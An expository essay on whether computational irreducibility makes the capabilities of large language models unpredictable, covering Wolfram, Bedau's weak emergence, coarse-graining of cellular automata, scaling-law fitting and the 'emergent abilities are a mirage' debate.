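Near the end of the essay, Wolfram says he thinks that training a neural network puts together "lumps of irreducible computation" that happen to meet the training objective, and the result is very unlikely to be a mechanism people can understand. In his view, some of that irreducibility can always "spurt out" and make the network do something nobody expected. He compares this to working with trained wild animals.

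The reasoning behind this view comes from an earlier essay, *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024). Wolfram replaced neural networks with much simpler systems, some of them close to cellular automata, and trained them by making small random changes. They learned their tasks, but in complicated ways for which he could find no simple explanation. He concluded that machine learning finds useful pieces of behaviour among the enormous variety that simple programs produce, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around instead of making bricks to fit.

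Wolfram therefore argues that anyone who wants to know in advance what a system will do, "or be able to do", has to make it computationally reducible, and that a reducible system can't use the full power of computation. In an interview, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (Mangu-Ward, 2024), he said that an AI restricted to predictable actions "can't do very much".

Wolfram comes close to a claim about capabilities with the phrase "or be able to do", but he is mostly concerned with guarantees about everything a system might do. His evidence that trained systems are irreducible is also indirect. He saw complicated patterns in small models and expected them to be irreducible, but a pattern can look complicated and still have a shortcut, as the powers of 3 written in base 6 do.

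### Havlík and weak emergence

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, concludes that predicting a model's abilities in advance is "very difficult and probably impossible". He points out that each artificial neuron does only simple arithmetic, yet he sees no analytical way to derive the whole network's abilities from the behaviour of its neurons, or to work out from the training data what the network will learn.

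Havlík compares networks to cellular automata and borrows the idea of weak emergence from another philosopher, Mark Bedau. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Bedau calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's rule and starting conditions, but only by simulating the system. The small parts and their rule fully determine the outcome, so weak emergence involves no mysterious new force.

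Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has five living cells. It grows wildly, and the only known way to find out whether the growth will stop is to run it, which shows that it stops after 1,103 steps. Bedau thinks that even an imaginary being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through those steps. He admits that he has no proof of this for the R pentomino and relies on experience with such systems. In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he treats weak emergence and Wolfram's irreducibility as the same thing.

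Havlík finds the word "simulation" confusing for neural networks and prefers "realisation". He hypothesises that one can learn what abilities a network will have only by bringing them into existence through training, writing that "one could assume that a similar principle might apply".

He is thinking of prediction as deduction from the parts to the whole. He is much less interested in comparing small models with large ones, and criticises Wei and colleagues for defining emergence by that comparison. If people had only ever built large models, he writes, nobody could say that an ability was missing from the small ones, but it would have arisen in the same way. He also thinks that abilities depend on the network's design, the data, the training and the prompts as well as on scale. That is a reason, unrelated to irreducibility, to distrust forecasts based on size alone.

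Bedau's work also suggests a kind of prediction that weak emergence does not rule out. In general, one has to run a particular random pattern in the Game of Life to find out whether it will soon produce a glider. But by running many random patterns, one can measure how often gliders appear and state the result as a law of probability. Bedau's later paper describes a variant of the game in which a cell is alive only if exactly three of its neighbours were alive a step earlier. Every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few stationary or blinking shapes. A person who has watched this a few times can predict it confidently, and needs a simulation only to find out which shapes will be left.

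In Bedau's account, such generalisations from experience don't count as derivations, because a derivation has to be exact and certain. A forecast from small models is one of these generalisations, so it won't necessarily fail even if a model's abilities are weakly emergent.

### Yampolskiy and smarter systems

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites irreducibility in support of a different claim. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people can't precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. He mentions Wolfram's idea alongside Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour.

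His own proof uses neither. He supposes that a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligent system. That person could then make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligent system as one smarter than any person.

The proof assumes that the person makes the predictions unaided. Someone who ran a copy of the system could predict its decisions without being any smarter, but would need all the computation that running the system takes. The proof also concerns particular actions, and a system's goal can be predictable when its actions aren't. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that people may predict an outcome without knowing the steps that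 lead to it.

Five years later, in *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) extended the claim to capabilities. He argues that advanced systems will have some capabilities that nobody can reliably foresee, and lists computational irreducibility among the difficulties. Here too he concedes that scaling laws can predict general improvement and that it may be possible to predict the development of specific capabilities. His remaining claim, that some capabilities will come as a surprise, is easier to defend than a claim about all of them, but it gives a developer no way to tell which ones will be surprising.

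People can reach a similar conclusion without appealing to irreducibility. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares the sudden appearance of new capabilities to water freezing or boiling at a certain temperature.

### The argument step by step

Neither Wolfram, Havlík nor Yampolskiy sets out a complete argument from irreducible computation to unpredictable capabilities. Put together, their claims suggest one like this:

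1. Training a language model means applying simple rules an enormous number of times.
2. A system of this kind is computationally irreducible, unless its behaviour is obviously simple.
3. So nobody can find the state of this system at a later time with much less work than running it.
4. So nobody can find out what a larger system of the same kind will do with much less work than running the larger system. (This is the step at which "this system at a later time" becomes "a larger system".)
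5. A model's capabilities are among the things that people can find out only by running the system.
6. Tests on small models take much less work than training a large one.
7. So tests on small models can't show what capabilities a large one will have.

Premise 2 is Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, and it has no proof even for Rule 30. Suppose that it is true anyway.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because a model with ten times as many parameters is a separate system with its own random starting parameters and training run, not a later stage of the smaller model. In a footnote, Bedau restricts his definition to one property of one system with one rule. He writes that laws covering many starting conditions, or patterns covering many systems, would need their own definitions.

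Applying premise 2 directly to the large model repairs the step and makes the comparison between sizes unnecessary. The large model's training run is then itself irreducible, so nobody can calculate its exact result from the model's rule and starting point with much less computation than the run takes. But a forecaster who tests small models measures some property of them and extrapolates, instead of attempting that calculation. The forecast assumes that large models resemble small ones in that respect, and irreducibility doesn't settle whether they do.

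The Game of Life can carry out any computation, yet tests on a small patch can still support a reliable forecast about a much larger grid. Suppose that, in tests, one in ten small random patches produces a glider within 100 steps. Now take a grid with fifty such patches, each more than 200 empty cells from the next. Nothing in the Game of Life spreads faster than one cell per step, so the patches can't affect one another in that time. The chance that at least one of them produces a glider is therefore 1 minus 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 99.5%. This forecast works because the patches don't interact, whereas the parts of a neural network do. Physicists have also proved that some specially designed systems change abruptly at a certain size. Anyone defending step 4 as a claim about small-scale tests would have to show that language models are more like those systems than like the separate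 patches.

Step 5 is just as important. Even if the exact result of a training run is irreducible, a score averaged over a thousand questions may not be. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues more generally that irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability. Wolfram himself gives some of the best reasons to be cautious here.

### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram has long held that irreducibility has exceptions. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (Wolfram, 2024), he writes that every irreducible system contains infinitely many pockets of reducibility, meaning questions about it that people can answer with limited effort. He thinks science succeeds by concentrating on these questions.

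In the bugs essay, Wolfram looked for three-colour cellular automata that double their input, so that a block of n non-white cells eventually settles into 2n non-white cells. Some work for small blocks and then fail, in one case at n = 14 and in another at n = 32. Another automaton produces a complicated pattern that looks just as likely to fail. It settles in roughly 9n steps, with fluctuations that look random, and measuring those times could never rule out a failure at some larger n.

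Wolfram nevertheless found an argument that it never fails. The complicated part of the pattern lies inside a white boundary, which he calls a rind. Under the automaton's rule, the rind can only stay where it is or move left, so the pattern can't grow forever. The pattern could still fail to settle if it started repeating, but the rind would then have to stop moving, and it can stop only if the activity inside dies out too early.

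The cells inside the rind have only two colours and follow the same table as the elementary cellular automaton Rule 122. Under Rule 122, a row with a black cell always leads to another row with a black cell. The activity therefore can't die out by itself, so the rind keeps advancing into it and the pattern always settles. The automaton doubles every input correctly, even though its details look unpredictable.

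Wolfram found this by looking at the whole computation instead of just the settling times. But he could find no obvious way to be sure that another, similar-looking automaton will never fail, even though it made no errors up to n = 100,000 and its settling time is close to 7.16n steps. So people can't be sure whether a system will surprise them just from how complicated it looks or how long it has worked.

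Finding a pocket of reducibility can be difficult, with or without AI. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour. The network predicted the simple parts of new patterns well, but got the complicated parts only roughly right.

Wolfram applies the same qualification to machine learning in his 2024 essay on the subject, calling it an "important loophole". A gas behaves smoothly at large scale although its molecules move in complicated ways, and he notes that large machine learning systems routinely show smooth training curves. He doubts that such curves reveal much about how a network processes information, and thinks a science of machine learning will need to find pockets of reducibility that match things people can measure and care about. A forecaster can often do without knowing how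 the network works as long as the test scores follow a regular pattern, but Wolfram's theory does not establish whether they do.

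## The view that large-scale behaviour stays predictable when the details are not

An engineer can predict the pressure in a gas cylinder without following any of its molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) asked whether the same is true of cellular automata whose exact future states can't be found without running every step. They noted that irreducibility seems to make physics impossible only if people need infinitely precise predictions, and usually they need much less precision. Even if nobody can skip ahead to the exact row at step 1,000,000, it might be possible to skip ahead to a less detailed version of it.

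They looked for such blurred versions in Wolfram's 256 elementary automata, and gave a fuller account two years later in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

### One symbol for each block

Their method, coarse-graining, starts by cutting the row into blocks of N cells. A projection, P, then replaces each block with one symbol. For example, P might make the symbol black if every cell in the block is black, and white otherwise. This loses information, because many different blocks get the same symbol.

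The shorter row of symbols is useful if it follows a rule of its own. If A is the original automaton and B is the coarse one, Israeli and Goldenfeld require that

P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x,

where Aᴺ means N steps of A. On the left, one runs the original automaton for N steps and then blurs the result. On the right, one blurs the starting row and then runs the coarse automaton for a single step. If the two sides always agree after one coarse step, they agree after any number of them, so anyone who wants only the blurred picture never has to run A.

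Testing a candidate projection takes a finite amount of work. In N steps, a block can be affected only by itself and its two neighbouring blocks. The test therefore runs A for N steps on every possible arrangement of three blocks and projects the middle block each time. If two arrangements project to the same three symbols, their results must match. If they don't, B would need two different outputs for the same input, and one has to try another projection or block size.

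A coarse automaton always takes less computation to run than the original. With N = 3, it has a third as many cells and needs a third as many steps, so it takes about a ninth of the updates. But it can still be as hard to predict as the original. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore call a system predictable only if the system itself, or some coarse version of it, is computationally reducible.

### From Rule 146 to Rule 128

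Their best-known example is Rule 146, a class 3 automaton whose pattern looks random:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let N = 3, and let P make a symbol black only if all three cells are black. To find the coarse rule, suppose that three neighbouring cells are black and ask what the previous row looked like. A black cell can come only from 111, 100 or 001. If the left one of the three came from 001, the middle one came from a pattern starting with 01, which never gives black. If the left one came from 100, the middle one must have come from 001, and then the right one came from a pattern starting with 01, which is impossible again. So all three came from 111, and the five cells above them were black. In the same way, those five came from seven black cells, and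 the seven from nine:

```
step 0   111111111
step 1    1111111
step 2     11111
step 3      111
```

A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were black at the start. This is Rule 128, in which only 111 gives a black cell.

The same kind of projection doesn't work for blocks of two. The rows 10 00 01 and 00 00 00 both project to three white symbols, but after two steps the middle block is black in the first (100001 becomes 1001, then 11) and white in the second.

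Rule 128 can be predicted without simulating it, because a cell is black after t steps if and only if it and the t cells on each side of it all started black. We can therefore tell immediately whether a given block in Rule 146 will be black at step 300, by checking whether 603 particular cells were all black at the start.

This prediction is exact, but it contains very little information because it covers only the disappearance of the long black runs. In a random row of a million cells, about 42,000 of the 333,333 blocks start out black. About 650 are black at step 3, about 10 at step 6, and probably none at step 9. The coarse picture then stays white forever, while the cells underneath keep forming a random-looking pattern. Once the last run of three black cells has disappeared, Rule 146 behaves exactly like Rule 18, which has the same table except that 111 gives white.

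### Relevant and irrelevant detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a projection can remove. A detail is irrelevant if it soon stops affecting how the automaton evolves. Rule 146, for example, has two pairs of six-cell blocks where replacing one block in a pair with the other changes nothing after a few steps. Giving each pair a single symbol leaves 62 symbols instead of 64. The coarse automaton keeps all the long-term behaviour of the original, so it is just as complex.

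A detail is relevant if changing it can alter the fine pattern indefinitely. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced a three-cell block in a row of Rule 146 with another block that also projects to white. The difference spread through the row in a complicated way and never died out. The coarse picture did not change, because every altered block still projected to the same symbol as before.

Turning a complex automaton into a simple one requires removing relevant detail, so the simple automaton cannot be used to answer some questions about the original.

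### How many automata have a coarse version

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary automata, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. They excluded projections that give every block the same symbol, which always work but are useless. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of each made by swapping left with right, black with white, or both. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they just lacked the computing power to find the right projections.

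Whether an automaton has a coarse version is a poor guide to whether it is irreducible. Rule 154 is among the 16 even though it is in class 2, which is supposed to be easy to predict, and the 240 include Rule 110, which is universal.

The high success rate surprised them, because a projection has to satisfy many conditions at once. They explain it by how little information the rules contain. A table for blocks of four cells has 4,096 entries of four bits each, or 16,384 bits in all, but a short program can generate it from the eight bits of an elementary rule. The table therefore has many regularities that a projection can use. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary automata had a two-colour coarse version. Among random four-colour automata, whose tables are the same size as those for blocks of two, only about one in 16 million did.

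They conjecture from this that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. They could not prove it, but experiments with thousands of random rules supported it. If the conjecture is right, we learn almost nothing about a particular automaton from the fact that it has a coarse version, and we need to look at what that version describes.

Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, used a faster method and found that the share of elementary automata with a coarse version rises strongly with block size. They call the ones without a coarse version "irreducible", which is not what Wolfram means by the word. Despite the title of their next paper, *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found* (2015), Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, still listed as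 an open question whether the remaining 16 have any coarse version. A search that fails up to one block size might succeed at the next, and they knew of no general way to prove that a coarse version doesn't exist.

Song and Grochow looked for every case in which one elementary automaton is a coarse version of another, using blocks of up to seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to assign two colours to the 128 possible seven-cell blocks, so they could not try them all. Their program chooses colours for a few blocks, works out which other colours those choices force, and backs up as soon as it reaches a contradiction. It found 56 new cases, all with blocks of five or six cells.

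All 56 lead to very simple automata. The paper lists 32 that lead to Rules 0 and 255, which turn every cell white or every cell black in one step. Another 12 lead to Rule 204, in which no cell ever changes.

### What coarse-graining does for Rule 110

Rule 110 is the most important test because it is universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld found two kinds of coarse version of it, and neither makes its interesting behaviour predictable.

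The first kind removes only irrelevant detail. With blocks of six cells, two of the 64 possible blocks can share a symbol, which leaves 63 symbols. With blocks of 12 cells, the number of symbols falls from 4,096 to 2,965. The reduction may grow with block size, but the gliders still move and collide in the coarse picture, so it is as hard to predict as Rule 110. The gain at each block size is a constant factor, like the gain from looking up ten steps at a time in a table.

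The second kind leads to Rule 0. It uses the fact that Rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010. A new white cell can come only from 111, 100 or 000, which leaves three possibilities for the white cell in the middle:

- If it came from 000, the cell to its left came from a pattern ending in 00, which gives white instead of black.
- If it came from 100, the cell to its right must have come from 001. The last cell then came from a pattern starting with 01, which always gives black instead of white.
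- If it came from 111, the cell to its left must have come from 011. The first cell then came from a pattern ending in 01, which also always gives black.

So 01010 can occur only in the starting row. Suppose P turns 01010 black and every other five-cell block white. After one coarse step, the whole row is white and stays white. This meets the formal condition, but it predicts only that 01010 will not appear after the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this version trivial.

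They also describe it as a case of an irreducible system with a reducible coarse version, but this description depends on what they mean by "irreducible". Their 2006 paper uses "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably, for lack of a better definition. Cook's theorem implies that Rule 110 is undecidable, but its irreducibility in Wolfram's sense is still a conjecture. They have proved only that an automaton with some undecidable questions also has some decidable ones.

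Two of their other examples are less trivial. One is a 14-state automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the blank entries in its table so that the cell keeps its state in those cases. Grouping the cells into blocks of two then gives a four-symbol coarse version in which nothing ever changes. The symbols represent three kinds of lasting structure in the original and leave out the more complicated activity.

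The other is a construction in which each cell contains a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves a coarse version that is easy to predict. This proves that a universal automaton can have an easily predicted large-scale description with some content. But the letters and digits never affect each other, so predicting the digits doesn't help predict the letters.

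### Valid descriptions and useful ones

In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney measured how much a coarse version of an automaton reveals about the original. They used mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They calculated it between three coarse cells and the six fine cells those three represent.

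They also relaxed Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition that the two routes agree for every starting row. They checked only some short rows and accepted coarse rules that would occasionally be wrong. With blocks of two cells, one such search found 322 coarse versions, compared with 182 under the strict condition.

Some of the extra coarse versions were much more informative. Rule 162 has an exact coarse version, Rule 128, and an inexact one, Rule 170, which moves the whole row one cell to the left at each step. Rule 162 has about 4.3 bits of uncertainty in every six cells.

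| Coarse version of Rule 162 | Bits in common after 4 coarse steps | After 10 coarse steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 (exact) | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Rule 170 (sometimes wrong) | 1.88 | 1.83 |

The exact version describes triangles that soon disappear, as in Rule 146, while the inexact one describes diagonal stripes that last. Weeks and colleagues conclude that a valid coarse version is much easier to find than a good one, and that many valid ones contain no information at all.

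This result is encouraging for forecasters, who can tolerate some errors and need to be right only about the systems people actually build, not about every possible starting row. A search for exact coarse rules could miss the descriptions most useful to them. Still, stripes that drift steadily across a row are easy to predict, and the experiments don't show that such an approximate rule exists for the gliders in Rule 110.

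### How precise a prediction has to be

The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi makes a more general case in *Setting the Demons Loose*, considering what a forecaster could not do under each of several possible meanings of "irreducible".

If irreducibility means that the system is subject to Turing's halting problem, no single algorithm can predict every case, but several algorithms could each cover many cases. If it means that no method scales better than running the system, it rules out faster methods only in the long run, because a method that scales badly can still be faster at first. The paper gives the example of counting bacteria that double every generation. Adding them one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, but this is still faster than an inefficient method with much better scaling until about the tenth generation.

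A third possible meaning is that prediction is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast exact method for it. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of towns, is also NP-hard. But people often find good approximate answers to such problems quickly. Tabatabaei Ghomi sees coarse-graining as another way of giving up some precision to get an answer.

On this view, irreducibility rules out only predictions that cover all cases, extend without limit or are perfectly precise, and no science makes such predictions. Weather forecasters grade their work with measures such as the Brier score, which runs from 0 for someone who is always certain and right to 2 for someone who is always certain and wrong. Suppose it rains on ten days in a row, and two forecasters each predict rain on six of them and dry weather on the other four. The one who is 60% confident every time scores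 0.48, and the one who is 90% confident scores 0.66. The score measures the quality of both sets of predictions, though neither is close to perfect. Beckage (2012) makes a similar point about ecosystems. Irreducibility rules out simplified models that lose no information, but it does not make all irreducible processes equally unpredictable.

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses this against philosophers who define emergence by irreducibility, as Bedau does with weak emergence. Every natural system would be emergent if they demanded perfect prediction, which would make the word useless. But if they accept imperfect prediction, an irreducible system may still be predictable.

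The argument shows that irreducibility alone does not imply unpredictability, but it does not show that an imperfect prediction is available in any particular case. For distant cells in the centre column of Rule 30, nobody knows a quick way to improve on the Brier score of 0.5 that a forecaster gets by always giving each of the two outcomes 50%. Approximation can also be hard. If the distances between towns can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a round trip through all of them within a fixed multiple of the shortest one, unless P = NP.

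The paper also relies heavily on coarse-graining, and claims that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view however one defines it. Its example reduces Rule 110 to Rule 0. But the 63-symbol version of Rule 110 is also a coarse-grained view, and it keeps all the complexity.

### Emergence as a shorter description

Other philosophers have tried to reconcile unpredictable details with regular large-scale behaviour. Huneman (2012), in *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution*, defends a computational account of emergence that allows higher-level behaviour to be predictable. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, extends Bedau's definition of weak emergence by also requiring that the system's large-scale states be compressible, meaning that they have a shorter description.

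Krakauer and colleagues treat the shorter description as the central requirement. Its coarse variables have to "screen off" the details, so that someone who knows those variables gains little by also knowing the microscopic state. People use such variables when they predict one another's behaviour from beliefs and desires without knowing anything about neurons.

A sudden jump in a language model's test score doesn't meet this standard. One would also have to find variables inside the network that explain the new ability without referring to individual parameters. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a possible example, a small network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, a much shorter description of the game than a list of move sequences. But another group thought the network was using many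 separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that it relied on the board representation to predict legal moves.

They also distinguish systems such as gases, in which simple parts produce complex behaviour, from systems that absorb complexity from their surroundings. Language models belong to the second group, because training adjusts each parameter separately to fit an enormous body of human writing. Such a system can have coarse variables but doesn't have to. In the extreme case, a network could keep absorbing facts about the world without ever forming a compact model of them.

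A good coarse description of a language model, if one exists, would make forecasting easier, and scaling laws may be such descriptions. Krakauer and colleagues don't claim to know which abilities such a description would cover. They write that there is no theory yet for predicting which tasks a model will manage just by getting larger and which require its internal structure to change.

### The variable that people care about

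Defenders of irreducibility can agree that every complex system has some predictable large-scale variables, but reply that the variables people care about may not be among them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's work supports the reply. They conclude that the choice of a coarse description depends on both the system and the observer, because the automaton determines which projections are valid and the observer chooses among them. The choice may be a poor one. In *About Coarse Graining by elimination of relevant degrees of freedom*, presented at a 2006 conference, Francois reported an objection from Todd Rowland of Wolfram Research that the method gives patterns too simple to help anyone understand complex behaviour. Francois added that finding block sizes and projections that work takes a search, so the method itself depends on running things to see what happens.

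In Rule 110, similar questions can differ greatly in difficulty. The pattern 01010 never appears after the first step, whatever the starting row, but no algorithm can determine for every starting row whether 01101001101000, the string from Cook's construction, will ever appear. Knowing that the first pattern is predictable doesn't help someone who needs to know about the second.

Similarly, a developer who needs to know whether a larger model will be able to exploit flaws in critical software cannot rely on a good forecast of its pretraining loss unless loss is reliably linked to that ability.

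Even a natural average can fail to follow a rule of its own. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. Black cells are cars, and each car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. The obvious coarse variable is the number of cars in each block of cells. With blocks of two cells, this number follows its own rule exactly, and its three possible values, zero, one and two, correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam.

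With blocks of three, the number of cars is no longer enough. Here are two rows on an otherwise empty road, each with two cars in the first block, and the same rows three steps later:

```
110 000 000   becomes   001 010 000
101 000 000   becomes   000 101 000
```

The middle block ends up with one car in the first case and two in the second, although the car counts were the same at the start. No rule that uses only the number of cars per block can predict both outcomes. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of Rule 184 with blocks of three, but it needs six symbols, while there are only four possible car counts. The extra symbols record something about how the cars are arranged, which makes the number of cars in each block predictable again.

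## The view that forecasts fail because of how small models are tuned and measured

In the traffic example, three-cell blocks were unpredictable only to someone who counted the cars and ignored their arrangement. Some AI researchers think forecasts about large models often fail for a similar reason. In their view, small models contain much of the information a forecaster needs, but people lose it by training those models with poor settings or scoring them too coarsely. If they are right, many forecasts failed because of bad experiments, and we can learn little from them about whether forecasting is possible.

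### The formula for loss

Forecasts of pretraining loss usually start from this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from small models. The term A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

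E, called the irreducible error, remains however large the model and its data become, because text is partly unpredictable. Many different words could follow "She was born in", for example, and even an ideal model can only give each one a suitable probability. Despite the similar name, irreducible error is unrelated to computational irreducibility, which concerns the amount of work a calculation takes.

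Suppose E is 1.7, both extra terms are 0.4 and both exponents are 1/3. The loss is 2.5. Eight times as many parameters would halve the first extra term, because the cube root of 8 is 2, and bring the loss to 2.3. More parameters alone could never bring it below 2.1. If the data also grew eightfold, the loss would be 2.1 and compute would be 64 times higher, since compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained several early language models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how each group counted parameters and tuned its runs. These details mattered most for the smallest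 models.

### Tuning the small models

Researchers choose the settings for a training run, called hyperparameters, before it starts. One of them is the learning rate, which controls how much each adjustment changes the model's parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho, Ullrich and Lotfi argue that poor settings are the main reason researchers have found scaling laws unreliable in small models.

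They chose seven settings at random for each run, with learning rates anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.1. They tried more than 800 combinations, or configurations, at each of four sizes: 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They fitted the formula to the best losses from these runs, used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to check their method, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. They also repeated the fit with fewer configurations:

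| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too much noise to fit a law reliably |
| 64 | A visible law, but poor forecasts |
| 256 | An accurate law |

With all the runs, the law's typical error at 268 million parameters was only about 0.004 bits per character (the loss measured per character instead of per token). Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. Gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the squared error by 98%, but the law was recognisable without this.

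Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random configurations has about a 28% chance of finding one this good at the smaller size and about 73% at the larger. Without enough tuning, the small models look worse than they are by amounts that vary from size to size, so the losses no longer lie on a smooth curve.

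Lourie and colleagues also found that fewer settings matter as models grow. For an idealised case without random noise, they calculated that if only one setting matters near the optimum, about 14 random tries get as close to it as 100 tries when two settings matter, or 858 when three do.

### How far the law reaches, and what it saves

A law that is accurate at 268 million parameters may still be wrong at much larger sizes. When the researchers fitted the formula to independent samples of 128 runs, the fits agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mostly because their values of E differed.

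Two invented curves show how this can happen. If x is the number of parameters divided by 4 million, curve A is 0.8 + 0.8x⁻⁰·²⁵ and curve B is 0.5 + 1.1x⁻⁰·¹⁶⁸. For simplicity, neither has a data term.

| Parameters | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1.600 | 1.600 |
| 8 million | 1.473 | 1.479 |
| 16 million | 1.366 | 1.371 |
| 32 million | 1.276 | 1.276 |
| 4 billion | 0.942 | 0.845 |
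| 1 trillion | 0.836 | 0.636 |

Over the first four sizes, the curves differ by at most about 0.006, so small measurement errors would make it hard to choose between them. At a trillion parameters, they differ by 0.2. Estimates of E become reliable only when the models are large enough for the curve to start to flatten, and those models cost more to train.

The same problem affected a comparison of two network designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which place normalization layers differently. When Lourie and colleagues estimated E separately for each design, post-norm's predicted performance overtook pre-norm's at sizes larger than any they had tested, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed that both designs had the same E. They preferred pre-norm because it did better at sizes near those tested and was easier to tune.

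If data grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with about a billion parameters therefore takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Trying 256 configurations at each of the four sizes from 4 million to 34 million uses about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

For a model with 268 million parameters, the forecast takes about as much compute as training the model five times, so it isn't a shortcut. For a model with 100 billion parameters, it would take only about 1/30,000 of the compute of a single training run. That would be a shortcut to the loss, though not to the exact parameters that training produces. But 100 billion parameters is about 3,000 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and the final test went up to only eight times that size.

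### Ten tokens in a row

A developer could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model would score on a test. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in scores come from how researchers mark the answers.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. If its loss on each token is L, then p = e⁻ᴸ.

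| Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |

If these are three models of increasing size, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily with size. But on a 100-question test, the first will probably score 0, the second about 3 and the third about 35. The scores seem to jump, as they did for three-digit addition.

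Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that had to be changed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. They also added more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts, although errors in real models aren't independent.

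They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the cases in another researcher's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities used one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct text, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The team also created jumps on purpose, using small networks that read handwritten digits. These networks improved gradually with size, but their ability seemed to appear suddenly when they had to read several digits correctly to earn a point.

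Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only "because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper concludes more cautiously that some of the abilities people had called emergent appear to be mirages, and it does not rule out real emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues considered this explanation in 2022. They checked three tasks using scores that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. But some of those scores also change abruptly. BLEU, for example, counts runs of up to four words that the output shares with the correct answer, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four.

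Other critics say that smoother scores don't always remove the jumps. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives modular arithmetic and French–English translation as examples. Smoother scores may also measure the wrong thing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a test of unscrambling words, the number of tokens needing correction was a poor guide to how often models got the exact word.

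Nine correct digits are useless to someone who needs a ten-digit account number, so the rise from 0.001 to 0.35 is a real change in what the model can do. The ten-token argument shows only that a forecaster might have predicted the change by measuring the smaller models better.

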